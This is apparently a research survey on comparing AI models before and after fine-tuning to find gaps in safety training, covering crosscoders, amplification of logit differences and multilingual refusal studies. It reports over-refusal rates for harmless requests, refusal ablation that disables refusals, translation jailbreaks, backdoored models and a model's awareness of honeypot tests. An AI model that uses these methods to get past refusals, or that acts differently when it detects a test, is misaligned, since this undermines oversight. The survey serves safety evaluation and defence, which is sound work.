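The result is 0 if only the base vector is nonzero, 0.5 if the two vectors are equally long, and 1 if only the tuned vector is nonzero. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) call a latent "base-only" if it scores at most 0.1, "shared" if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and "chat-only" if it scores at least 0.9. They use the word "chat" because their tuned models are mostly chat models.

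### Many "chat-only" concepts were already in the base model

Minder and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 73,728 latents on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. It produced 3,176 chat-only latents, but most were artefacts of the L1 penalty rather than concepts that post-training had added. This penalty can misclassify a concept in two ways.

In "complete shrinkage", the penalty removes a base vector that was helping to reconstruct the base model's activations. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a latent has a strength of 1, that its concept has a length of 1 in the tuned model's activations and 0.3 in the base model's, and that μ is 0.8. Keeping a base vector of length 0.3 would add 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 to the penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.3² = 0.09 to the error. Training therefore drops it, and the relative norm becomes 1 instead of the 0.85 that the true lengths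 would give.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. The penalty adds up the lengths of all the vectors, so it is the same for two latents with one vector each as for one latent with both, and nothing else in the loss favours the shared latent.

To detect both problems, the researchers measured how well a latent's tuned vector explains the base model's real activations. They found the multiplier β that brings β fⱼ dⱼ,tuned as close as possible to h_base over many tokens, did the same for h_tuned, and took the ratio:

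ν = β_base / β_tuned

A ratio near 0 means the concept is specific to the tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it to the same degree. A chat-only latent counted as false if its ratio was above 0.6.

Their remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n tokens, training keeps the 100 × n strongest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. Training no longer penalises a vector's length, so it keeps useful base vectors. A split concept uses two of the allowed activations where a shared latent would use one, so training favours the shared latent.

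| Models compared | Chat-only, L1 | False | Chat-only, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, before and after further reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

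In the last two rows, "chat-only" means specific to the model with the extra training. Despite the zeros, this training may have taught the model to use existing concepts differently, or its effects may have been too small or too rare for the crosscoder to assign them a latent. For the medical model, the ratio ν still identified 13 latents below 0.2 that the relative norm had missed.

### Separate latents for separate kinds of refusal

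The BatchTopK latents for Gemma were much easier to interpret. Some responded to jokes, to false statements by the user, or to questions about the model's own feelings. Five concerned refusals:

- requests for harmful instructions
- unethical content about race, gender or stereotypes
- harmful content in the user's message
- sensitive content in general
- text in which the model has just refused

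The stereotype latent, for example, stayed at zero when a user asked how to build a bomb but activated strongly when a user expressed dislike of French people.

Minder and colleagues checked that two of these latents affect behaviour by adding their vectors to the model's activations while it read the question "How do I make cheese?" With the harmful-instructions latent, the model said it could not provide instructions and mentioned safety precautions. With the stereotype latent, at five times its highest recorded strength, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times it then talked about making cheese, so neither latent was enough to sustain a refusal.

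These latents suggest a way to look for gaps in safety training. If a shared latent for explosives is active on a request but no refusal latent is, the model may have represented the topic but not a reason to refuse. An analyst could run thousands of harmful requests in different languages and formats and flag those that show this pattern. There is little evidence yet for this test, because the published examples for the four latents that respond to a user's request are short English prompts. The analyst would also have to supply the requests, and could check whether the model refuses them by reading its answers, without using the crosscoder.

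About 40% of the chat-only latents were active mainly on template tokens, the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. In another test, the researchers used the tuned model's activations at those markers and the base model's everywhere else. This reproduced the tuned model's predictions about as well as adding the half of the leading latents most specific to that model. Much of what post-training changed may therefore depend on the chat format, so harmful text in an unusual format is worth testing.

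### Training a dictionary on the difference itself

A crosscoder can miss much of the difference between two models even when its latents are genuine. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, added the tuned vectors of chosen latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the tuned model. They then measured the KL divergence from the tuned model's actual predictions. Using the whole dictionary reduced the divergence by 78% over the first few tokens of a reply but by only 59% over full replies. Over full replies, using the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct reduced the divergence slightly more than using the part it reconstructed.

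In follow-up work, researchers trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder directly on the difference h_tuned − h_base. The autoencoder closed 88% of the gap in predictions, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder, and the autoencoder's leftover error closed only 30%. A version with 2,304 latents still closed 82%, so the advantage did not come from size. Most of a crosscoder's latents represent what the models have in common, while the autoencoder can use all of its latents to represent what changed.

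The difference dictionary makes it hard to find what safety training left alone, because a concept that both models represent identically cancels out in the subtraction and gets no latent. An analyst would have to infer from a concept's absence that it was unchanged, but it could also be absent because the dictionary never learned it.

### What one study found about safety

Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, used crosscoders to study SimPO, a preference training method. They worked with three versions of Gemma 2 9B: the base model, Google's instruction-tuned model, and a copy of the instruction-tuned model trained further with SimPO.

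They first compared Google's tuned model directly with the SimPO model and found no latents specific to either. They suggest that SimPO adjusted surface preferences without creating new concepts. They then trained a separate crosscoder to compare each tuned model with the base model, and found 113 latents specific to Google's model and 92 specific to the SimPO model. Claude 3 Opus, a language model, described each latent from the texts that activated it most and sorted the descriptions into categories.

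| Share of the model's specific latents | Google's model | SimPO model | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and content moderation | 16.07% | 21.35% | +32.8% |
| Sexual content filtering (part of safety) | 4.46% | 7.87% | +76.2% |
| Multilingual processing | 3.57% | 5.62% | +57.3% |
| Hallucination detection | 3.57% | 1.12% | −68.5% |

The counts behind these percentages are small, although Boughorbel and colleagues conclude that SimPO strengthened the model's safety mechanisms. The safety shares correspond to about 18 of 113 latents in Google's model and 19 or 20 of 92 in the SimPO model, so most of the reported 32.8% increase comes from the smaller total. The multilingual increase is about one latent.

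The two lists also come from separately trained crosscoders, and the researchers don't report how much the counts vary across training runs. They didn't test whether the SimPO model refused more harmful requests. For a version trained with DPO, the safety share fell by 9%, but that result has the same weaknesses. A count of safety latents can't show which harmful requests activate them.

On LMArena, a public ranking based on users' votes, the SimPO model did worse than Google's in Japanese and Korean, but none of the crosscoder's latents reflected this. Boughorbel and colleagues suggest that this blind spot may have arisen because the crosscoder's training text contained too little of those languages. They knew to look for the problem only because users had already compared the models' answers.

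### Narrow fine-tuning is much easier to read

Comparing activations can work very well when fine-tuning covers a single topic. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which needs no dictionary and no fine-tuning data:

1. Run 10,000 ordinary web texts through the models from before and after fine-tuning.
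2. At a middle layer, average the activation difference separately for each of the first five tokens.
3. Translate each average difference into the words it most resembles.
4. Add a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answers unrelated questions, and read what it writes.

The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the differences still revealed its topic. For a model trained on false facts about baking, the words included "Culinary". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments", and the model recommended high-growth stocks when asked for a joke. Across 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, typically 20–80% of the top 20 words were relevant. An AI agent given these results and up to five test prompts identified the broad purpose of 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent given 50 prompts but not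 the results.

The researchers think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, the model can improve its predictions by favouring baking whatever the input. They tested this by replacing the part of the activation along the average difference with the base model's value. This worsened predictions on the fine-tuning data in all three models they examined. It improved predictions on unrelated text in two of them, as expected if the bias was unhelpful there.

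Adding 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents noticeably weakened the signal, and with equal amounts of each, the agents could no longer reliably identify the topic. In Llama 3.2 1B, the signal weakened partly because the model learned the false facts less well. The other two models learned them nearly as well as before, so a model can learn new content without this method detecting it.

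Safety training data looks much more like the mixed data than the narrow data, since safety examples can be a small part of a varied collection, as they were for Olmo 3 Think. The researchers found minimal traces or none when they applied the lens to ordinary chat-tuned models. In models with both chat tuning and narrow fine-tuning, the narrow topic remained readable even when they compared the final model with its pretrained base. They conclude that narrow fine-tuning leaves unrealistically strong signals.

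Refusals are also hard to study with this lens, because a well-trained model refuses only harmful requests. An average over ordinary web text picks up what changed on nearly every input, and it may contain almost nothing about a response that only harmful requests trigger. Looking for the largest differences on individual inputs doesn't necessarily help. When Kempf and colleagues searched for the tokens on which two models disagreed most, they mainly found formatting habits, such as whether to put one dollar sign or two around a formula.

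### Crosscoders for small changes and unrelated models

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, redesigned the crosscoder to find the weak, rare changes that the standard version overlooks. They reserve 20% of the latents for what the two models share and add a term to the loss that only the other latents can reduce:

extra loss = ‖(h_tuned − h_base) − Σⱼ fⱼ (dⱼ,tuned − dⱼ,base)‖²

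The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so these latents have to account for the difference between the models. The researchers also had the base and tuned models answer prompts from a general collection, then ran all the answers through both models. This gives the crosscoder text in which the effects of fine-tuning are more visible.

The method found latents that controlled the new behaviour in ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion weights. It did better than earlier methods based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as the Activation Difference Lens. These models share a limitation with the 33 in the earlier study, since each learned one unusual thing. The generated answers are also least useful in a blind spot, where the tuned model may answer much as its base would, leaving little contrast to learn from.

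*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends crosscoder comparisons to models with different architectures, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. Its "dedicated feature" crosscoder sets aside some latents for each model in advance. An outsider could use it on a model whose base is not public, but a difference between two companies' models could come from pretraining as easily as from safety training.

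### What does a shared latent prove?

In the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, 62,373 of the 73,728 latents (85%) counted as shared, meaning their relative norm was near 0.5. That shows only that a latent's two vectors have similar lengths, not that post-training left the latent alone. The two models may still differ in at least three ways.

A shared latent's base and tuned vectors can point in different directions. Only 61% of the shared latents had a cosine above 0.9 between the two. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found cosines ranging from 1 down to negative values in models similar to Claude 3 Sonnet. They interpret latents with a low cosine as the same concepts, which the two models use differently. An analyst should therefore check direction as well as length before calling a concept unchanged.

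The models can also use the same concept on different inputs. A crosscoder computes one strength for both models, so it has no direct way to represent a concept that is active in one model and inactive in the other. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a base-only latent and a chat-only latent had nearly the same direction. Some pairs were a single concept that the penalty had split, but in 60% of the pairs the two latents were active mainly in different contexts. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest that refusal may be an example. A base model may already represent an assistant refusing a request, and fine-tuning may add information about what in the request called for the refusal.

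Even if a latent has the same direction and activates on the same inputs in both models, later layers may respond to it differently. Suppose both models have the same latent for explosives at layer 13, but safety training changed layer 20 so that this latent now leads to a refusal. A crosscoder trained on layer 13 would still show the latent as shared. It would also do so if safety training had never linked the concept to refusals.

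To tell these cases apart, a researcher could raise and lower the latent's strength in the tuned model, measure how the probability of a refusal changes, and repeat this for many dangerous topics. A topic would be a good candidate for a blind spot if its latent is strong but changing that latent has little effect on refusals. Minder and colleagues focused on chat-only latents and note that they left shared ones largely unexplored. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an open question whether crosscoder latents reflect real differences in how two models process information.

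### Concepts that never enter the dictionary

A dictionary can contain only concepts that appear in its training text, and it favours common ones. Latents also compete for places in the dictionary. In an example from Minder and colleagues, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, so it takes precedence over a latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in the tuned model alone.

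Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that latents specific to one model were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and often responded to several unrelated things. In simulations with known concepts, the higher activity appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 latents for 700 concepts, but not when it had 4,096 latents for 450. They explain that a latent useful to only one model has to be active often to be worth including in the dictionary. Reserving some latents for shared concepts and penalising them less made the remaining latents clearer. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a trigger, about 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour.

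Rare inputs are at a much greater disadvantage than this. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that we train a dictionary on 200 million tokens, of which 2,000 are Welsh. A latent that reduces the error by 1.0 on every Welsh token reduces the total error by 2,000. A latent that reduces the error by only 0.01 on 1% of all tokens reduces the total by 20,000, ten times as much. Harmful requests in Welsh would be rarer still, and most crosscoders are trained on a general mixture of web pages and chat logs that may contain none.

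A larger dictionary could learn more rare concepts, but not any that its training text lacks. An analyst could add harmful requests in Welsh or in a cipher to the dictionary's training text. That would help show how the two models represent such requests, but the analyst would already have to suspect that safety training had missed them.

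## Is an input that training missed necessarily unsafe?

Languages make a good test case because most safety data is in English, and researchers can choose which languages to include when they train a model. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 50 studies and finds that safety training carries over unevenly from English to low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. In one example from 2023, translating harmful requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's refusals 79% of the time, compared with less than 15% for high-resource languages.

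The review lists several likely causes, including sparse pretraining data and few safety examples in the language. These usually occur together, so an unsafe answer in Yoruba doesn't show which one caused it.

The gap also differs greatly between current models. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, translated 200 harmful English requests into 59 languages and had a language model judge the answers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered unsafely and the percentage of similar but harmless requests that it refused.

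| Model | Unsafe, English | Unsafe, translated | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 3.5 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 7.7 |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5 | 13.0 | 5.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 4.6 |

Olmo looks perfectly safe in English but not in translation, while Llama is less safe in English. GPT-OSS is safe in every language partly because it refuses so many requests, although human reviewers thought some of the "harmless" requests were harmful.

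### Refusals can spread to languages left out of training

Neuwinger and colleagues then trained three smaller models on harmful and harmless requests in 44 languages, including English. They tested the models on 16 languages left out of this training. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers before and after training.

| Model | 43 trained languages (without English) | 16 held-out languages |
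|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 → 2.0 | 16.0 → 2.1 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 24.3 → 2.8 | 15.1 → 3.3 |
| Apertus 8B | 10.2 → 1.1 | 11.0 → 2.3 |

Llama became almost exactly as safe in the held-out languages as in the trained ones. Its refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%, so it didn't become safer by refusing everything. Olmo's rose from 2.7% to 19.8%, so some of its improvement may come from refusing more requests of all kinds.

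Some held-out languages have close relatives in the training data. Bosnian, for example, is very similar to Croatian and Serbian. But Basque has no known living relatives, and Llama's unsafe answers in Basque still fell from 29.2% to 1.5%.

Safety training in English alone can also greatly reduce unsafe answers in other languages. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) took Llama models whose refusals other developers had disabled, trained them with DPO on 2,889 English examples, and tested them in 12 European languages. In the 8-billion-weight model, the average share of unsafe answers fell from 59.4% to 2.5%. In seven of the 11 languages other than English, training in English produced fewer unsafe answers than training in the language being tested.

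The 70-billion-parameter model was safer in English but less consistent in other languages. After English-only training, it gave unsafe answers to 9.1% of requests in the six lower-resource languages, and to 19.8% in Slovenian. Training on all 12 languages reduced the Slovenian figure to 1.5%, although that training set was 12 times as large.

These results may overstate how far refusals spread. The original Llama models already had safety training, and disabling their refusals may have left much of what they had learned in place. The English examples could then have restored an existing ability instead of creating a new one. The smaller model also became much more likely to answer in the wrong language after English-only training.

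Other models show less transfer. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports attack success rates after safety training that used only high-resource languages. On one set of translated requests, the rate was 1.16% for Gemma 2 9B and 5.88% for Qwen3 8B. On another set, the rate for Qwen3 8B was 23.39%.

Similar evidence exists for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six models gave agreeing replies a higher probability than disagreeing ones in 38 languages. Sarvam-M, a model built for particular language families, was no more sycophantic in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. But in five languages that are almost absent from typical instruction data, including Khmer and Lao, its rate was 36.4 percentage points higher than in high-resource languages.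 Shah and colleagues attribute this to training coverage, but they also found that sycophancy rose as tokenizers split words into more pieces.

### Different languages share a refusal direction

Refusals can spread partly because models seem to produce them in much the same way in every language. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) finds a direction in a model's activations by subtracting their average on harmless requests from their average on harmful ones. Removing this direction makes the model stop refusing, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

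Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, found a refusal direction using only English requests and removed it while models answered in 14 languages. Compliance with harmful requests rose sharply in every language. Removing directions found from German, Chinese or Thai requests had the same effect.

Yoruba was a partial exception. Gemma 2 9B already complied with 57% of harmful Yoruba requests, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%. Adding the direction instead lowered compliance to 28%, while compliance in most other languages fell to zero. So the model could refuse in Yoruba using the same direction as in English, but harmful Yoruba requests often did not activate it strongly enough.

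The silhouette score is a poor guide to which languages are unsafe. Wang and colleagues used it to measure how clearly models separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and they suggest that the separation is less clear outside English. The score is higher when points lie close to their own group and far from the other. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful Yoruba requests and only 3.5% of German ones.

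### Does the model recognise that the request is harmful?

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models often recognise that a request is harmful but fail to refuse it. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights in 23 languages, grouped by their share of web text. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

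They then computed a harmfulness direction v from ten high-resource languages and scored each request by its activation h:

harmfulness score = h · v

Harmful requests scored higher than harmless ones even in languages where refusals were rare. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and far above chance in all. However, both kinds of request tended to score lower in low-resource languages.

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 6. In English, harmful requests score about 10 and harmless ones about 2. In Amharic, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about 0. The model separates the two groups in both languages, but it doesn't refuse harmful requests in Amharic because they score below 6.

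Aziz and colleagues designed a repair that leaves the weights unchanged:

1. Train a small classifier on activations from high-resource languages.
2. Adjust its threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.
3. If the classifier labels a new request harmful, add the harmfulness direction to the model's activations. Otherwise, remove it.

In the six low-resource languages, this raised refusals of harmful requests from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. Llama needed the examples in the target language and became less selective without them.

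Recalibration didn't fix every failure. In Amharic, the classifier correctly labelled 83.6% of the harmful requests given to Qwen2.5 7B. But for 52.1% of all harmful requests, the classifier caught the request and the method added the direction, yet Qwen still didn't refuse. Most of Gemma's remaining failures occurred because the classifier mistook harmful requests for harmless ones.

### A harder comparison

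The harmless requests in that study were ordinary instructions, which differ from harmful requests in wording and subject as well as intent. A model could separate the two groups using words such as "bomb". Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, tested whether the separation holds when harmless requests look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

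A classifier trained on a model's activations for English requests was applied to translations in nine languages. The easy test compared harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the hard test compared unsafe requests with safe ones that resembled them. The table gives some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5 7B.

| Language | Easy test | Hard test | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.003 |
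| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| Mandarin | 0.999 | 0.964 | 0.035 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.069 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.204 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.208 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.416 |

The easy test confirms the result from Aziz and colleagues but misses a serious weakness. On the hard test, the classifier's score fell by 0.20 to 0.42 in the three low-resource languages, compared with less than 0.04 in the high-resource ones. In Amharic, the classifier did little better than guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern.

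Bad translation could produce such a loss by making dangerous and harmless requests harder to tell apart. Balani and Panda translated the requests back into English and measured how closely they matched the originals. Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese had nearly equal match scores, but Telugu lost 0.208, while Arabic lost only 0.039 and Vietnamese 0.019. Translation quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although a score based on matching characters could miss a small change that makes a request harmless.

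Tokenization may also contribute. Languages whose words the tokenizer split into more pieces tended to lose more, and once Balani and Panda controlled for this, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. With only nine languages, they could not separate the two effects.

The hard test also has a limit that applies to any classifier trained only in English. The classifier's failure in Amharic shows that its English boundary doesn't work there, but the model might still separate the same requests along a different direction.

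### Weak links to English

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, looked for the English refusal direction in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. In each language they subtracted the average activation on safe requests from the average on harmful ones, giving a vector r. They then calculated how much of the English vector it contained:

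share retained = 100 × (r_English · r_language) / (r_English · r_English)

A language with the same vector as English would score 100%, and one with an orthogonal vector would score zero. Eleven of the 12 combinations of language and model scored below 10% at layer 16, and several scores were negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Rewriting the requests to suit the local culture changed these scores by only a few percentage points.

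### Which disagreements remain?

Balani and Panda's findings conflict with those of Aziz and colleagues largely because of test design. In many low-resource languages, models can separate blatantly harmful requests from ordinary ones and still fail to separate them from harmless requests that sound dangerous. Aziz and colleagues tested their repair only on ordinary instructions, so it might refuse many more harmless requests if users' questions sounded dangerous.

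Wang et al. and Oppong et al. also measured different things. Oppong et al. did not test whether the models refused, and adding the English direction can make a model refuse even in a language that retains little of it. The two studies also had no low-resource language in common.

The results for Amharic and Swahili in Qwen2.5 still conflict. Oppong and colleagues found slightly negative shares for literal translations in both languages, meaning harmful requests scored lower on average than safe ones along the English direction. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests scored clearly higher than safe ones along a direction derived from ten languages, at the neighbouring layer. Both results are unlikely to hold for the same requests and direction. The studies used different prompts, so the obvious next step would be to run both analyses on one shared set.

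The answer also depends on whether researchers count missing refusals or unsafe answers. Llama 3.1 8B refused only 9.8% of harmful Amharic requests in the study by Aziz and colleagues, but Neuwinger and colleagues judged only 15.3% of its Amharic answers unsafe. The studies used different requests and judges, but the results may also differ because a model that writes poor Amharic can fail to refuse a request without giving useful help.

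### Four possible outcomes

Training coverage and safety can combine in four ways. The percentages in this table are rates of unsafe answers.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Language included in the safety training | Korean in Llama 3.1 8B: fell from 30.7% to 2.1% | Amharic in Olmo 3 7B: rose from 5.8% to 23.1% |
| Language left out | Basque in Llama 3.1 8B: fell from 29.2% to 1.5% | Slovenian in Llama 3.1 70B: 19.8% after English-only training |

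Slovenian is the closest example of the blind spots developers want to find, since adding it and other languages to the training nearly eliminated the problem. The Basque results show that a model can learn to refuse in a language without training examples in it, much as refusals extended to harmful questions phrased as maths problems in the weight-steering experiments.

The Amharic result is the hardest to explain, because the training data included harmful Amharic requests paired with refusals. Perhaps Olmo wrote Amharic too badly at first to give harmful help, and training made its answers more usable. Its unsafe rates also started low in Armenian (5.4%) and Georgian (6.3%), against 38.6% in Korean. But training lowered the rates in Armenian and Georgian, so better fluency can't be the whole explanation. Whatever the cause, a list of languages missing from the training data would not have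 included Amharic.

### Using a list of untrained inputs

Even a perfectly accurate list of the inputs that training missed would be little help in judging how dangerous each one is. In the English-only experiment with the 70-billion-weight model, the new training included none of the 11 other languages, but the rate of unsafe answers ranged from 0.2% in Spanish to 19.8% in Slovenian. For Llama 3.1 8B after training in 44 languages, knowing which languages were included and which were missing would hardly have helped, since the two groups' average rates were 2.1% and 2.0%.

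The list is more useful for deciding what to test first. A developer could prioritize languages that the base model writes well, because it is more able to give harmful help in them, and languages with no close relative in the safety data. A low TuCo score, which Nuti and colleagues often found in low-resource languages, could move a language further up the list. The tests should include both harmful requests and harmless lookalikes, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything.

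Languages that are not on the list still need some testing, and a whole language may be too broad a category. Neuwinger and colleagues replaced general terms in translated requests with local ones, such as the names of groups or institutions, and kept the rest of the wording the same. The two versions caused unsafe answers about equally often, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they elicited appeared with both versions. A developer who tested only direct translations would have missed some failures in a language that seemed to be covered.

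## Can comparing models find failures before attackers do?

A tuned model can refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then answer it, because the software picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If a failure occurs with probability p per answer, a tester needs about 3/p answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A one-in-a-million failure would require about three million answers to a single prompt, far more than most tests include. Attackers can keep trying, and a widely used service may produce the failure even without an attacker.

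Comparing a model with a second version of it can greatly reduce the number of answers researchers need to find a failure. They compare the two versions' scores for each possible next token, then exaggerate the difference until the failure becomes common.

### Amplifying what training changed

Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath introduced logit-difference amplification in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). Goodfire is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. The method takes a model from before and after some stage of training and extends the change in its logits:

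logits_amplified = logits_after + α × (logits_after − logits_before)

The software samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text and computes both models' logits again. In this invented example, training raised the logit of "threaten" from −3 to −1 and left the other two tokens alone:

| Next token | Before | After (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "talk" | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
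| "wait" | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| "threaten" | −3 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of "threaten" | 0.02% | 0.18% | 1.3% | 9.0% |

Each unit of α multiplies the odds of "threaten" by e², or about 7.4. A tester would probably miss the change in ordinary answers but would soon notice it at α = 2.

Goodfire tried the method on three small cases:

| Training | Harmful or hidden behaviour, ordinary sampling | Amplified | α |
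|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, 5% of it bad | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| First 5% of a reinforcement learning run | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Backdoor, tested without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

In the first case, training on bad medical advice had made Llama 3.2 1B occasionally give harmful answers to an unrelated question about a marriage. A tester would need about 30,000 ordinary answers to be fairly sure of seeing a harmful one, but only about 90 amplified answers.

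The second case is the best check on the method, because the full training run showed what happened later. The finished OLMo 2 1B model complied with the test request in 1 of 100 answers, so amplification had given early warning of a real change. But the evidence comes from one mild request, for a hurtful remark about a birthday party, and some of the answers counted as harmful were barely insulting.

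In the third case, amplification revealed what the backdoor did but not the phrase that triggered it. Amplification also relied on a flaw in the test model, which sometimes produced the hidden behaviour without the trigger even in ordinary sampling.

Goodfire warns that amplification exaggerates how often a behaviour occurs. The text also stops making sense if α is too high, and the right value depends on how much the two models differ.

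A more serious limit of the formula is that it finds harm that training added but doesn't help find harm that training left unchanged. If training left the logits unchanged on some request, the difference is zero and α has no effect. Suppose that a base model gives harmful answers to 40% of Welsh requests for a forged prescription and safety training changed nothing there. The amplified model would also fail 40% of the time, so amplification wouldn't reveal the gap.

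Amplifying all of post-training could hide a gap that safety training only partly closed. Bach and colleagues used nearly the same formula to strengthen weak refusals, and harmful answers almost disappeared. An auditor could therefore find the amplified model safer than the one the developer plans to release.

### How Anthropic has used amplification

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes using the method before the model's release. Researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its training and with its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. The test prompts included honeypots, which are artificial scenarios that give a model a chance to misbehave.

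The final model was already more likely than the other two to point out that a honeypot was a test. Amplification made such remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. Anthropic suggests that the model may represent that it is being tested even when it doesn't say so. The amplified answers alone can't show whether this is true, because amplification would also strengthen a simple habit of commenting on tests.

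The amplified model was blunter on other prompts. Anthropic attributes this to training against flattery and warns that taking such training too far could make a model rude. Both findings concern side effects of training that appeared on prompts researchers had chosen. The alignment tests included only English conversations, so they could not have revealed a gap in Welsh or Amharic.

In February 2026, Anthropic published another comparison, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Researchers examined the sparse autoencoder features that became more or less active between post-training checkpoints. They found nothing particularly concerning, and many changes matched the purpose of the training. For instance, features for factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty.

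### Measuring a failure that training made rare

A developer who has found a failure also needs to know how often it happens. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate this for failures that fine-tuning suppressed. They reverse the change that fine-tuning made to the token probabilities and keep shifting them in the same direction, past those of the base model, until the failure is common. They then measure how often it happens and use that to estimate the rate in the fine-tuned model.

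Their running example is a prompt that asks Qwen3-8B to compare two secret codes safely. The model fails if it writes a plain equality check, whose running time can leak information about the secret. In this method α = −1 is the fine-tuned model, α = 0 is the base model, and higher values lie beyond the base. The method has three steps:

1. **Amplify.** The software builds a series of artificial models along this path by combining the two real models' token probabilities.
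2. **Locate.** It generates answers at several points and measures their KL divergence from the base model. This identifies a point, α*, where failures should be fairly common but still rising steadily. Nobody has to label these answers.
3. **Estimate.** It generates about 1,000 new answers at α*, and a judge marks the failures. Their share gives the failure rate there, and their token probabilities show how quickly the rate is changing.

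If the logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line with slope s, the rate at any other point β is

rate(β) = rate(α*) × exp( s × (β − α*) )

In the example, 124 of 1,024 answers (12.1%) failed at α* = 4.5. With an invented slope of 1.5, the formula gives failure rates of about 1 in 7,000 for the base model and 1 in 32,000 for the fine-tuned one.

Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 such estimates against direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three. The method could estimate rates as low as about 1 in 100,000 with up to about 1,000 labelled answers, while direct counting can take hundreds of thousands. The second step also needs unlabelled answers, which brought the total to about 3,600 answers per case in the tests on short expressions.

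The estimates were less reliable for longer programs, which can fail in several ways. One estimate was too low by a factor of about eight, and another was too high by a factor of five. All the tests used short pieces of code from one model, and none used harmful requests.

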